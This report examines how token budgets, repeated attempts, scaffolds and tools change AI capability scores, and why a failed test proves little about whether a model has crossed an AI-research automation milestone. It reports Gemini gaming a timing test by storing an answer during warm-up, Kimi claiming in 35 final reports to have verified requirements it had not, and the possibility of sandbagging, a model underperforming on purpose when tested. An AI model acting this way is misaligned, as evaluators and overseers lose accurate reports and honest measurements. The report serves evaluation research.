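# How much elicitation is needed before an AI research automation milestone can be called uncrossed

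## What a research automation trigger is and why a negative test can mislead

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides it into proposing and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including most of the coding and data collection), running them, often across many machines, and analysing the results. AI systems now do a growing part of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The AI-written share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of R&D work that AI systems finished by themselves, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026.

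Full automation of AI research would create a feedback loop in which better models do more research and the research yields better models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the resulting speed-up could outpace the ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how states could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that before anyone builds systems capable of automating AI research, governments should know when to step in.

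A research automation milestone is a stated level of AI ability to do AI research. The example used throughout is a model that takes a research question, a codebase and time on a computing cluster, and returns a finished result without human help. The question might be whether a certain change to the training data makes small language models better at arithmetic. A finished result would be the trained models, the measurements and a write-up that an experienced researcher would accept.

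A trigger is a rule that attaches an action to a milestone. The action can be as mild as a notice to a government office or as drastic as a halt. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls the abilities that set off such responses "tripwire capabilities" and recommends a significant buffer between the abilities a project must report and those that would stop its work. A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), contains a mild trigger. A developer would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a model has shown unprompted that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This would apply only if the developer also has reason to expect serious implications for national security or public safety. The bill is not law, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) records that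 it was introduced and referred to committee on 25 June 2026.

Triggers appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can still agree on one. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, argues in a call for research proposals that someone who thinks the milestone is decades off gives up little by making an "if-then commitment" to act when it arrives. IFP, a Washington think tank, hopes in a 2026 report that concrete thresholds could bring rival camps to a compromise for much the same reason. But the dispute then shifts to whether a model has reached the milestone, which evaluators must judge from tests. If they conclude that it has not, that is a negative finding, and the trigger has no effect while the finding stands.

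### What a test consists of

A test of a research milestone has five parts: a set of tasks, a model, a scaffold (software that lets the model act in steps and use tools), a budget and a scoring rule. In an example protocol for measuring autonomous ability from METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the evaluators first tune their set-up on practice tasks. They then run the model on a separate set of tasks, with a fixed token budget for each task and several runs where needed, and score every run. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word.

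METR sorts its tasks by how long they take a skilled human. Level 0 holds tasks of one to four minutes, and each level above holds tasks four times as long, up to level 6, which runs from 64 to 256 hours. Replicating a machine-learning paper sits at level 4, among tasks of four to 16 hours. To get a single score, the evaluators average the success rates within each level, add the averages to get a number L, and convert it to hours:

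H = 4^L / 60

METR gives the example of a model with success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on levels 0 to 4 and zero above that. The sum is 3.34, and H comes to about 1.7 hours. (The time horizons that METR now publishes rest on a stated success rate, such as 50%, and not on this sum.)

Such a score can be very sensitive to the scaffold. If a better scaffold raised the success rate on the level 4 tasks from 0.1 to 0.6 and changed nothing else, L would rise by half a point and the score would double to 3.4 hours, even though the model stayed the same. The score therefore measures the whole set-up, most of which the evaluators chose.

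### Why a failure proves little

On the arithmetic question discussed earlier, the model writes the code, starts the training runs, hits an error on the cluster, and uses up its tokens while still reading log files. The evaluators record a zero. The model may be unable to diagnose a broken training run, it may have needed twice the tokens, or the cluster may have been rejecting its jobs because of a fault that a human colleague would quickly have had fixed. The score does not distinguish between these explanations. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists similar incidental failures, in which an agent that could complete a task is stopped by a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a button it cannot click.

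If the model returns a sound result and the evaluators have ruled out cheating, leaked answers and human help, they can conclude that the model can do the task.

A little notation makes the asymmetry exact. Let s(x) be the model's score under a set-up x, meaning a particular scaffold, budget, set of tools and so on, and let X be all the set-ups that somebody could realistically build. The model's ability is the best score available anywhere in X:

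ability = max s(x), over all x in X

A test tries one set-up, x₀, or a handful. Since s(x₀) cannot exceed the maximum, every measured score is a lower bound on ability. If the milestone corresponds to a score of T, a single x with s(x) ≥ T proves that the model has reached it, but proving that it hasn't requires showing that s(x) < T for every x in X. Nobody can test every set-up in X.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude from this, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper ones, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. Philosophers make a related distinction between having an ability (competence) and showing it (performance). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies this distinction to AI systems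 and cites an account in which a system has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A failed run is therefore evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the run gave the model a fair chance to try.

Repeating the same test does not solve this problem. METR found that results can vary considerably between identical runs, so under its protocol, evaluators who need 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold should repeat the tasks until the confidence interval falls below it, or else treat the model as above it. Repetition reduces the effect of chance on the estimate of s(x₀) but leaves every other set-up untried, so even a very narrow confidence interval can miss the score the model would reach with a better set-up.

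A negative finding can still be useful evidence. Barnett and Thiergart say only that a failure is not strong evidence "on its own". A failure after a long and competent attempt does make it less likely that the model has the ability, and METR drew a practical line on that basis. It judged a model scoring below one hour on its scale unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold scale-up. This is a probability judgement that leaves room for error, not an upper bound, and most policies will have to rely on something like it. To interpret such a judgement, the reader must know how hard the evaluators tried. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) expresses the usual view that a claim that a model cannot do something is "only as good as the effort spent asking". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, observes that a claim about ability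 that leaves out the set-up is a claim about a testing configuration.

### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and the score it could reach with more or better elicitation. Nobody observes the full gap, and a team that raises a model's score has measured only the part it closed.

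Wording the instructions well is the cheapest form of elicitation. Beyond that, evaluators have four main levers.

The inference budget is the limit on the tokens, time, attempts or money that the model may use. Research uses many tokens because the model has to read code, logs and its own earlier notes, and a small budget can end a project that was going well.

A scaffold lets the model work in steps, and can also store its notes and let it call other copies of itself. Given the arithmetic question, a bare chat model can only describe an experiment, while a model with a scaffold can run one, look at what went wrong and try again.

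Tools are the resources that the scaffold lets the model use, such as a program that executes code, a web search, a debugger or the cluster's job queue. If the evaluators leave one out, an easy step may become impossible.

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Unlike the other elicitation methods, it changes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It is also the hardest method for outsiders to use. METR says in the notes to its evaluation resources that it could probably improve its own elicitation a good deal, especially with access to model weights or a more flexible fine-tuning service.

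How large X is depends on who will use the model, and this is where research automation differs from other dangers. Barnett and Thiergart point out that, for misuse, evaluators have to do better than the attackers, who may be amateurs. For research automation, the users would be the staff of the company that made the model. They have the weights, the cluster, months of time and a strong commercial reason to get everything they can out of the model. A week-long test with only public access covers a small part of what they could do. Barnett and Thiergart also raise a worse possibility, that a model might recognise the test and underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging.

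### Three ways for a warning to come late

Suppose evaluators test a model against the example milestone in March and report that it falls short, but by September it turns out that the company has had a model past the milestone for months. This could have happened in three different ways.

A negative test in March could mislead in three ways. The evaluators may have under-elicited the model, which would have produced the finished result that month with a larger budget or a working debugger. The March finding may have been right by every method then known, but in June somebody built a better scaffold that allowed the same weights to cross the milestone. Or the model may never have reached the milestone, but the company finished a stronger successor in May, four months before the next scheduled test.

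Each of these failures needs a different remedy. More effort on the day of the test would have caught the debugger problem. More effort in March would not have produced the scaffold, which did not exist until June, so evaluators need to allow for later gains or retest when better methods appear. METR's protocol provides for such an allowance by having evaluators adjust the measured score for what the model might reach after some months of further elicitation, then compare the adjusted score with the threshold. The successor model problem depends on how often companies test. Barnett and Thiergart describe it as evaluations spaced so far apart that a dangerous ability arrives between them. This report focuses on under-elicitation and later enhancement because in both cases the model that crossed the milestone is one the evaluators had already tested and cleared.

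The causes are less separate for this milestone than for most, because a model that can do AI research can also work on closing its own elicitation gap. METR's list of level 4 (day-long) tasks includes modifying an agent's scaffold to improve its performance. A model that does well at such tasks could speed up both the enhancements that make an old negative finding obsolete and the development of its successor.

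### The opposite error

A trigger can also fire too early, on an ability that does not carry over to real research. The lower-bound argument still holds, because a success proves that the model can do the task in the test. Whether that task represents a real research project is a separate question, which test designers call construct validity. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model scoring 60% on a standard question set will probably score about the same on more questions of that kind, but they add that real tasks do not come from standard sets.

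There are good reasons to expect a gap between test results and actual research ability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to train on, and that test questions often leak into training data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that current benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and include little on choosing which ideas to pursue. *What Lies Beyond Perception* points out that when human graders miss distinctions the task depends on, nobody can tell their passes from those of competent graders. This matters for grading research write-ups, which may be polished but wrong.

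A single success also doesn't establish reliability. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but it needed one avoidable manual intervention after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. This is good evidence that the task is feasible, but little evidence of how the next twenty attempts would go. Anyone defining a milestone as research "without human help" would have to specify whether such a run counts.

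False alarms have downsides. IFP warns that slowing AI development could delay economic growth and new treatments for disease. A company forced to halt over an ability that exists only on a benchmark will also be slower to cooperate the next time. For its own early protocol, METR advised setting thresholds very conservatively and, once a model crosses one, often pausing to build better tests before paying for expensive safeguards. But METR also recognized that a company that has just crossed a threshold would have every reason, and plenty of opportunity, to design the new tests to produce the result it wants.

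## How token budgets and repeated attempts change the score

The inference budget is the easiest part of a test to change. Increasing it takes money and time but doesn't require new software or access to the model's weights. Evaluators can spend it on one long attempt (serial compute) or on many separate attempts (parallel compute).

In a long attempt, the model can recover from mistakes, such as a crashed training run on the example question about training data and arithmetic. Separate attempts let it choose its approach afresh, so it may commit early to a hopeless experimental design in one attempt and happen to choose a good one in the next.

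### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, an evaluator who runs the task once or twice will most likely record no successes. With 14 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%, and with 45 attempts it is about 90%.

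The formula holds for a single task but misleads when p is an average over many. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task in one half of a test, and no chance in the other half, also averages 5%. Making 14 attempts at every task raises that average to only 39%, and no number of attempts will raise it above 50%.

The formula also counts a success whenever any attempt works, which helps a user only if somebody can tell which attempt it was. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether a hacking agent has found the hidden password, but no comparable check exists for the arithmetic question. Fourteen attempts produce up to 14 plausible write-ups, and picking one at random brings the success rate back to 5%. If a reviewer accepts every sound write-up and wrongly accepts one in ten of the others, an accepted write-up is sound with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or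 about 34%. METR's (2026) review of ways to measure model ability cites an earlier finding that, without automatic checking, the common methods of choosing among answers stop improving after several hundred samples.

Even a perfect checker runs into diminishing returns. For tasks with a graded score, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, approximate the expected best of N attempts as

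μ + σ √(2 ln N)

where μ is the average score of one attempt and σ its standard deviation. Going from ten attempts to 100 adds less than one standard deviation. Across their 12 long optimisation tasks, 50 agents working separately achieved 81% to 100% of the gain that 100 agents did.

Whether a research milestone should account for repeated attempts depends on who checks the results. A company looking for faster code can run 100 attempts and keep the fastest, so the best of 100 is a fair measure of what the model can do for it. The company would not get the same benefit if a researcher had to read a write-up of every attempt.

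### How the score rises with the budget

A capability curve shows how a model's score changes with its inference budget. A single score describes the model well enough if the curve flattens early, but if the curve is still rising when the test ends, the reported score depends on where the evaluators stopped.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular examined how success on hacking tasks changes with the budget. They tested models released through November 2025 on subsets of their private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically give. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

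The success rate rose by about the same number of points with each doubling of the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which is a little over five points for each of 4.6 doublings. High scores are therefore expensive, because each further gain of that size requires doubling the budget again. Single runs at the 50-million-token limit still averaged only about $10, and none reached $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each.

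AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar result from a more realistic exercise, in which models must break into simulated networks through a long chain of steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. One of these networks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested got through it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

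Evaluators can draw the curve by recording the score throughout one long run or by doing separate runs with different limits. METR warns that the two methods may give different results, since an agent told it has a week may plan differently from one told it has a day. A score taken early in a long run may therefore understate how well the model would do with a short deadline.

### Beyond hacking tasks

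The March study left open whether the same holds for other kinds of work. In June, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks under one protocol, and added AISI's existing data from two cyber tests. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt depending on the benchmark.

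All six models used the same simple scaffold, a loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result. Two features let them use a large token budget. The first was context compaction, which replaced the older part of the running text with a summary written by the model once the text passed 130,000 tokens. This let the model keep working beyond the length of text it can read at once. The second was resubmission, which let a model submit up to 999 answers per run, though a separate model ended the run if the first kept submitting the same answer. In half the runs the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

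The table compares the largest token budget in common use with the study's budget. The last two columns show two ways of using the study's budget, either all on one run or split equally across ten runs, with a success counted if any of the ten succeeds.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → study budget (tokens) | Gain in points | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M → 10M | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
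| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 → 5M | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M → 30M | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 → 10M | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because some evaluators already use large budgets. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which started from a lower budget, reported that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the same two benchmarks. Larger budgets raised performance by about 22% on mathematics and academic questions.

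AISI does not state whether these gains are relative or in percentage points, but the June figures suggest they are relative. The FrontierMath score rose 11.7 points from about 51%, a relative gain of 23%. A gain of 22 points would be nearly double the gain on either FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam in the June study. The 25% gain for software is therefore probably relative too, equivalent to a rise from 52% to 65%.

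HealthBench is the exception, as all six models stopped improving within its usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times as large added almost nothing. AISI attributes this to a lack of feedback, saying that more compute helps most when an agent can run its code or try its exploit, and helps little when it can't find out that it is wrong. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious, and accept that the curve may be flat because of their scaffold or the model that graded the answers.

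Within the study, feedback also affected how much further submissions helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. Even the 9-point gain relies on lenient scoring, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, whether or not the model could have identified it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. Within a single run, as across repeated attempts, the model has to recognize which of its answers is correct.

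The researchers call their results a conservative lower bound. They used one scaffold and left out more elaborate methods, such as branching searches guided by a checker. Their FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. They also found that published scores are hard to compare, because 42 of the 61 sources that reported results on these benchmarks gave no token budget.

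### Dividing a fixed budget

Ten short runs beat one long run on every benchmark in the table, but the total token budget needed for this differed. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs did better once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath and the two software benchmarks, they did better only near the top of the budget range, since a tenth of a smaller budget was too little to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did slightly worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

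Some of the 28-point gain on HealthBench may come from noisy grading, because taking the best of ten grades favours answers that the grader happened to overrate. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the noise cancels out because errors in both directions were about equally common, but that reasoning applies to an average score.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares long sessions with repeated independent attempts to work out when a session stops being worth extending. If one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are n to m that the first side has the best one. Ten times as many attempts therefore gives odds of ten to one, which is a 400-point lead on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Extending a session is a better use of tokens than restarting only while it gains more than 400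 points for each tenfold increase in budget.

Liu and colleagues ran four agent systems on 14 open-ended problems with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several systems beat the yardstick early on, but all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets. On a shape-packing puzzle, the crossing came at 38 million tokens. With 100 million tokens in total, three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session (odds of more than four to one) and 355 points higher than ten short ones. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that an agent commits early to an approach and has increasing difficulty abandoning it.

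At very small token budgets, separate attempts can beat one longer attempt. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared separate attempts with a single agent that revised its code after feedback, using 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 80% and the single agent solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, separate attempts solved 78% and the single agent solved 93%. A longer attempt can help only if the agent has enough tokens to read the feedback and act on it.

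Evaluators can also run agents in teams that share notes, rather than running one agent or many isolated ones. Wang and colleagues found that on one machine-learning task, extending a session from six hours to 12 raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. But when they grouped 100 agents into ten note-sharing teams, the best team scored on average 27% higher than the best of 100 separate agents. So if scores level off under one way of spending the budget, the model has not necessarily reached its limit.

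### Time horizons and the pace of progress

For its short cyber tasks, AISI uses an 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explains the method. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

AISI capped these runs at 2.5 million tokens, knowing that this was low. Without the cap, the models solved so many tasks that nobody could calculate a horizon. The cap also kept the horizons comparable between models, but it understated all of them. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that take a human eight hours or more. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so its failures on that task were due to the cap alone.

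In July, AISI estimated horizons at larger budgets with a statistical method that accounts for the cut-off. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon at the frontier from about two hours to about 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

Models also appeared to improve faster when given a larger budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every four months at the low budget, they would double every two and a half months at the high one. A government that followed only the low-budget trend would underestimate both the models' capabilities and their rate of improvement.

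The trend is steeper because newer models gain more from extra compute. McFadyen and colleagues traced most of the improvement to newer models solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Token savings were less regular. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test, so one model's success on a task does not guarantee that the next model will succeed on it.

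### How many tokens a long task needs

A fixed token budget lowers scores most on long tasks, because they need more tokens. AISI plotted the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each task against the time a skilled human would need, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. The relation is a power law with a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions.

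These two statements do not fit together easily. AISI's graph and wording both suggest that it fitted tokens to human time:

tokens = c × (human time)^b, with b between 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a 40-hour week would then use 13 to 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If the one-hour task uses 5 million tokens, the week-long task uses 66 to 200 million, well short of billions. Under the rule of thumb, token use rises a thousandfold from a one-minute task to a one-hour task, which implies an exponent of about 1.7.

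Most of the conflict would be resolved if AISI had fitted human time as a function of tokens. An exponent of 0.7 would then mean that tokens grow as human time to the power 1.4, which is consistent with about 15,000 tokens for a minute, 5 million for an hour and a billion for a week. But AISI says the compute a task needs depends on its length, so the first reading, in which tokens grow as human time to the power 0.7, is more likely. In July, AISI listed the paper with the full analysis as forthcoming. Until the fit is published, the rule of thumb is best treated as a loose guide to orders of magnitude.

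There are also reasons to think the fitted exponent is too low for planning a test. It describes the success that used the fewest tokens, and evaluators cannot count on a run using so few. Long tasks that needed more tokens than the cap allowed were not recorded as successes, which flattens the slope. Errors in the estimates of human time flatten it too.

Two other studies support a loose link between human time and tokens. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits tokens per correct answer to the solving times of the fastest humans on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. The exponent for GPT-5.4 was 0.64, but the fit excluded puzzles that the model failed more than half the time. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports only a modest correlation between human ratings of difficulty and tokens used on 500 software repairs (a Kendall rank correlation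 of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). About one in 15 of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

### Extrapolating to a week of work

AISI's two horizon figures allow a rough estimate of the budget for longer work. The budget grew 20-fold and the horizon grew sevenfold. If the horizon grows as a power of the budget, the exponent is

log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65

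A 40-hour horizon is about 2.9 times as long as a 14-hour one. Reaching it would take about five times the token budget (2.9^(1/0.65)), or roughly 250 million tokens per attempt. At the prices AISI paid in March, that would cost less than $300.

Other figures give similar answers. The model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to four hours implies an exponent of 0.60 and a budget of about 290 million tokens. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Lyptus Research found GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from 2 million to 10 million tokens. Those figures imply an exponent of 0.76, which gives a budget of about 200 million tokens when applied to AISI's 14 hours, though Lyptus measured horizons at 50% success.

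These figures imply that token use grows faster than task length, while in AISI's fit it grows at the same rate or more slowly. Both can be right, because a budget large enough for 80% success has to cover many runs that happen to need more tokens than the shortest one.

The estimate of 250 million tokens is a weak forecast for AI research. Any two points fit a power law perfectly, so the calculation cannot show whether the curve bends. The upper point is itself an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Both points also come from hacking tasks, where the agent learns at once whether it has succeeded. In research, a misleading result can look like a discovery for weeks, and AISI expects weaker gains where feedback is late or noisy. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) found that when agents trained other models,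 extra tokens on the harder problems helped them refine their first strategy but not find a better one.

Research also uses resources that a token count doesn't include. On the arithmetic question, the model has to train several small language models, and a larger token budget helps little if the model has no computing time left to train them. For this reason, METR recommends including the cost of experiments in the budget.

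The estimate is still useful for judging a failed test. If an agent fails a week-long research task with 5 million tokens, it had about a fiftieth of what the cyber figures suggest it would need, so the failure reveals little about its ability. If it fails with 250 million, evaluators still need evidence that more compute had stopped helping. AISI's planned "minimum informative budgets" are meant to provide that evidence.

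## How scaffolds and tool access change the score

A larger token budget helps only if the scaffold, the software around the model (many papers call it a harness), lets the model use it. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. Kimi's script left the image editor waiting for input that never came. One scaffold put no time limit on commands, so the model received nothing more and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output. Kimi made the same mistake in a second scaffold, which stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then found the cause, checked the image that the script had already written, and passed after 11 minutes. The first failure is therefore not evidence that Kimi can't recover from such an error.

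### The parts of a scaffold

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list the usual parts of a scaffold in *Just a Wrapper?*, a study of how much scaffolds matter. The table lists the main parts and the failures each can prevent on the arithmetic question.

| Part | What it does | Failure it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Action loop | Runs the model's commands and returns the results | A training script crashes and the model never finds out |
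| Context compaction | Replaces older text with a summary | Log files fill the space the model can read, and work stops |
| Memory | Stores notes and results outside the running text | The model repeats an experiment that already failed |
| Planning prompts | Ask for a plan, a task list or a review of progress | The model forgets to train a comparison model on the old data |
| Skill documents | Give written instructions for a type of task | The model wastes hours working out how to start a job on the cluster |
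| Calls to other models | Hand a piece of work to another copy or another model | Reading a large codebase crowds out the research question |
| Self-checking | Makes the model test its work before submitting | A mistake in the measurements reaches the write-up |
| Selection among attempts | Compares several versions and keeps the best | One unlucky design, or a bad late change, spoils the result |

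Gundlach and colleagues could not separate the contributions of these parts in their data. Most evidence on individual parts comes from researchers reading through the runs.

The action loop also determines when a run ends, and a bad stopping rule can end a promising run. One scaffold that Li, Zhou and colleagues tested stops a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept sending an incomplete edit command. Kimi avoided that error in a second scaffold, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. The second scaffold also resumed 100 runs in which a reply had hit the output limit, and 48 of them went on to score above zero. A third scaffold ended a run as soon as a reply hit the limit.

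Kimi needed compaction on only one of 63 hard command-line tasks, each with an eight-hour limit, and it worked well there. It cut about 834,000 tokens to a 7,800-token summary that kept the measured scores, the rejected options and the point at which to resume. The run still failed, because the model checked its work against the wrong standard. A week-long project would need many such summaries, and there is little evidence on how much information they would lose.

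In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how memory affects agents' scores on AI research and engineering tasks. They gave seven models 36 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. Each task had a time limit of two to 12 hours and was scored from 0 to 1. About halfway through a run, they erased everything the agent had learned, including its notes and code comments, and left only its current solution. They then compared the agent's next solution with the one it produced when it kept its notes. On the 32 tasks that allowed the comparison, keeping the notes raised the next score for six of the seven models, by 0.04 to 0.15. In a few cases, the notes also preserved a wrong conclusion from earlier in the run.

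They also tested a simple kind of skill document, in which each model wrote down lessons from one task to use on others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 0.093 on average, and its zero-scoring runs fell from 13 of 57 to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.017. On one task, Gemini's lessons led it to store an answer during the warm-up and return it during the timed test, which raised its score without making the program faster. A scaffold can therefore inflate a score as well as depress it, so evaluators should read the best runs as closely as the worst.

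Plans keep a long project in order but can keep a model working on a bad idea. In a run that METR (2026) describes, Claude Opus 4.5 did not identify its solution as poor until the last step of a four-step plan, and it submitted the solution anyway. A prompt to reconsider can help. Li, Yang and colleagues had a model improve a scaffold automatically, and one resulting rule requires the agent to check after every five saved versions whether progress has stalled. On one task the agent then switched from Python to C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. Another rule requires the agent to restore its best version before it finishes. In the original scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final versions scored only about 80% of its best earlier score, compared with 98% for Claude Opus 4.7.

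Self-checking is less reliable. Kimi failed 45 command-line tasks in one scaffold and ended 35 of them with a final report. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that in all 35 reports it claimed to have verified every requirement. One task required a simulated game console to reproduce a reference image exactly. Kimi compared two different frames and took the match as proof. When the scaffold prompted it to check again, it spent seven more turns on the same faulty comparison. Research write-ups are at least as vulnerable to this problem, because the model chooses what counts as evidence for its own conclusion.

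### Tools, computing resources and private code

Code execution lets a model run experiments, and web and literature search lets it find what others have tried and how they measured it. The available accelerators, the chips that train AI models, limit how many small models it can train before the deadline. A job scheduler spreads those training runs over many machines. A company's own agents may also have access to the company's private codebase and documentation, including a working training pipeline and records of past experiments.

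A missing resource can remove whole tasks from a test. Li, Zhou and colleagues used only the 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 that do not need an H100, an Nvidia accelerator, so their results provide no evidence on work that does. Infrastructure failures can also be mistaken for a lack of ability. Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that when Anthropic staff ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. In tests for the coding benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 13 attempts failed because two scaffolds gave the agent a different version of a program from the one the grader used.

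More tools do not always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

An outside evaluator may test a weaker system than the company uses. On the arithmetic question, the outsider's agent has to build a training pipeline and may have only a few accelerators, while the company's agent starts from working code and can queue jobs on a large cluster. The company's advantage isn't certain, because a large private codebase can confuse its agent. The company may also have a stronger unreleased model. Li, Yang and colleagues spent about $100,000 on model use for their evaluation, and few outside groups could afford to repeat that for every new model.

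Outsiders can use the scaffolds that companies sell, but these are not always the best ones. On the three benchmarks that Li, Zhou and colleagues used, OpenAI's Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score. Anthropic's Claude Code gave Claude Opus 5 its highest score on two of the three.

Training may be a bigger obstacle for outsiders. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that a company can train a model inside its own scaffold while adapting the scaffold to the model. An outsider who can't train the model can't copy that advantage. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) found some support for this with agents in a simulated household. Training with a good scaffold improved the agents, but adding the scaffold only after training gave little of that benefit.

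### Three comparisons of scaffolds

Gundlach and colleagues analysed results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of scores and costs. On most of its benchmarks, models ran both in a scaffold built for that benchmark and in the same general-purpose scaffold. Most of the specialist scaffolds raised accuracy, although some did so by using far more tokens. In the strongest cases, switching scaffolds cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. After adjusting for price and benchmark, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when the scaffold changed.

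These results depend heavily on the general-purpose scaffold used as the baseline. If that scaffold is poor, ordinary ones look excellent by comparison. The specialist scaffolds may also fit their own benchmarks too closely to help elsewhere. The study is good evidence that a poor scaffold can hide ability, but it can't establish how much further the good ones could be improved.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled test, with hypotheses registered in advance. Five models attempted 139 GAIA questions three times in each of three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, a plain action loop. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before using any tools.

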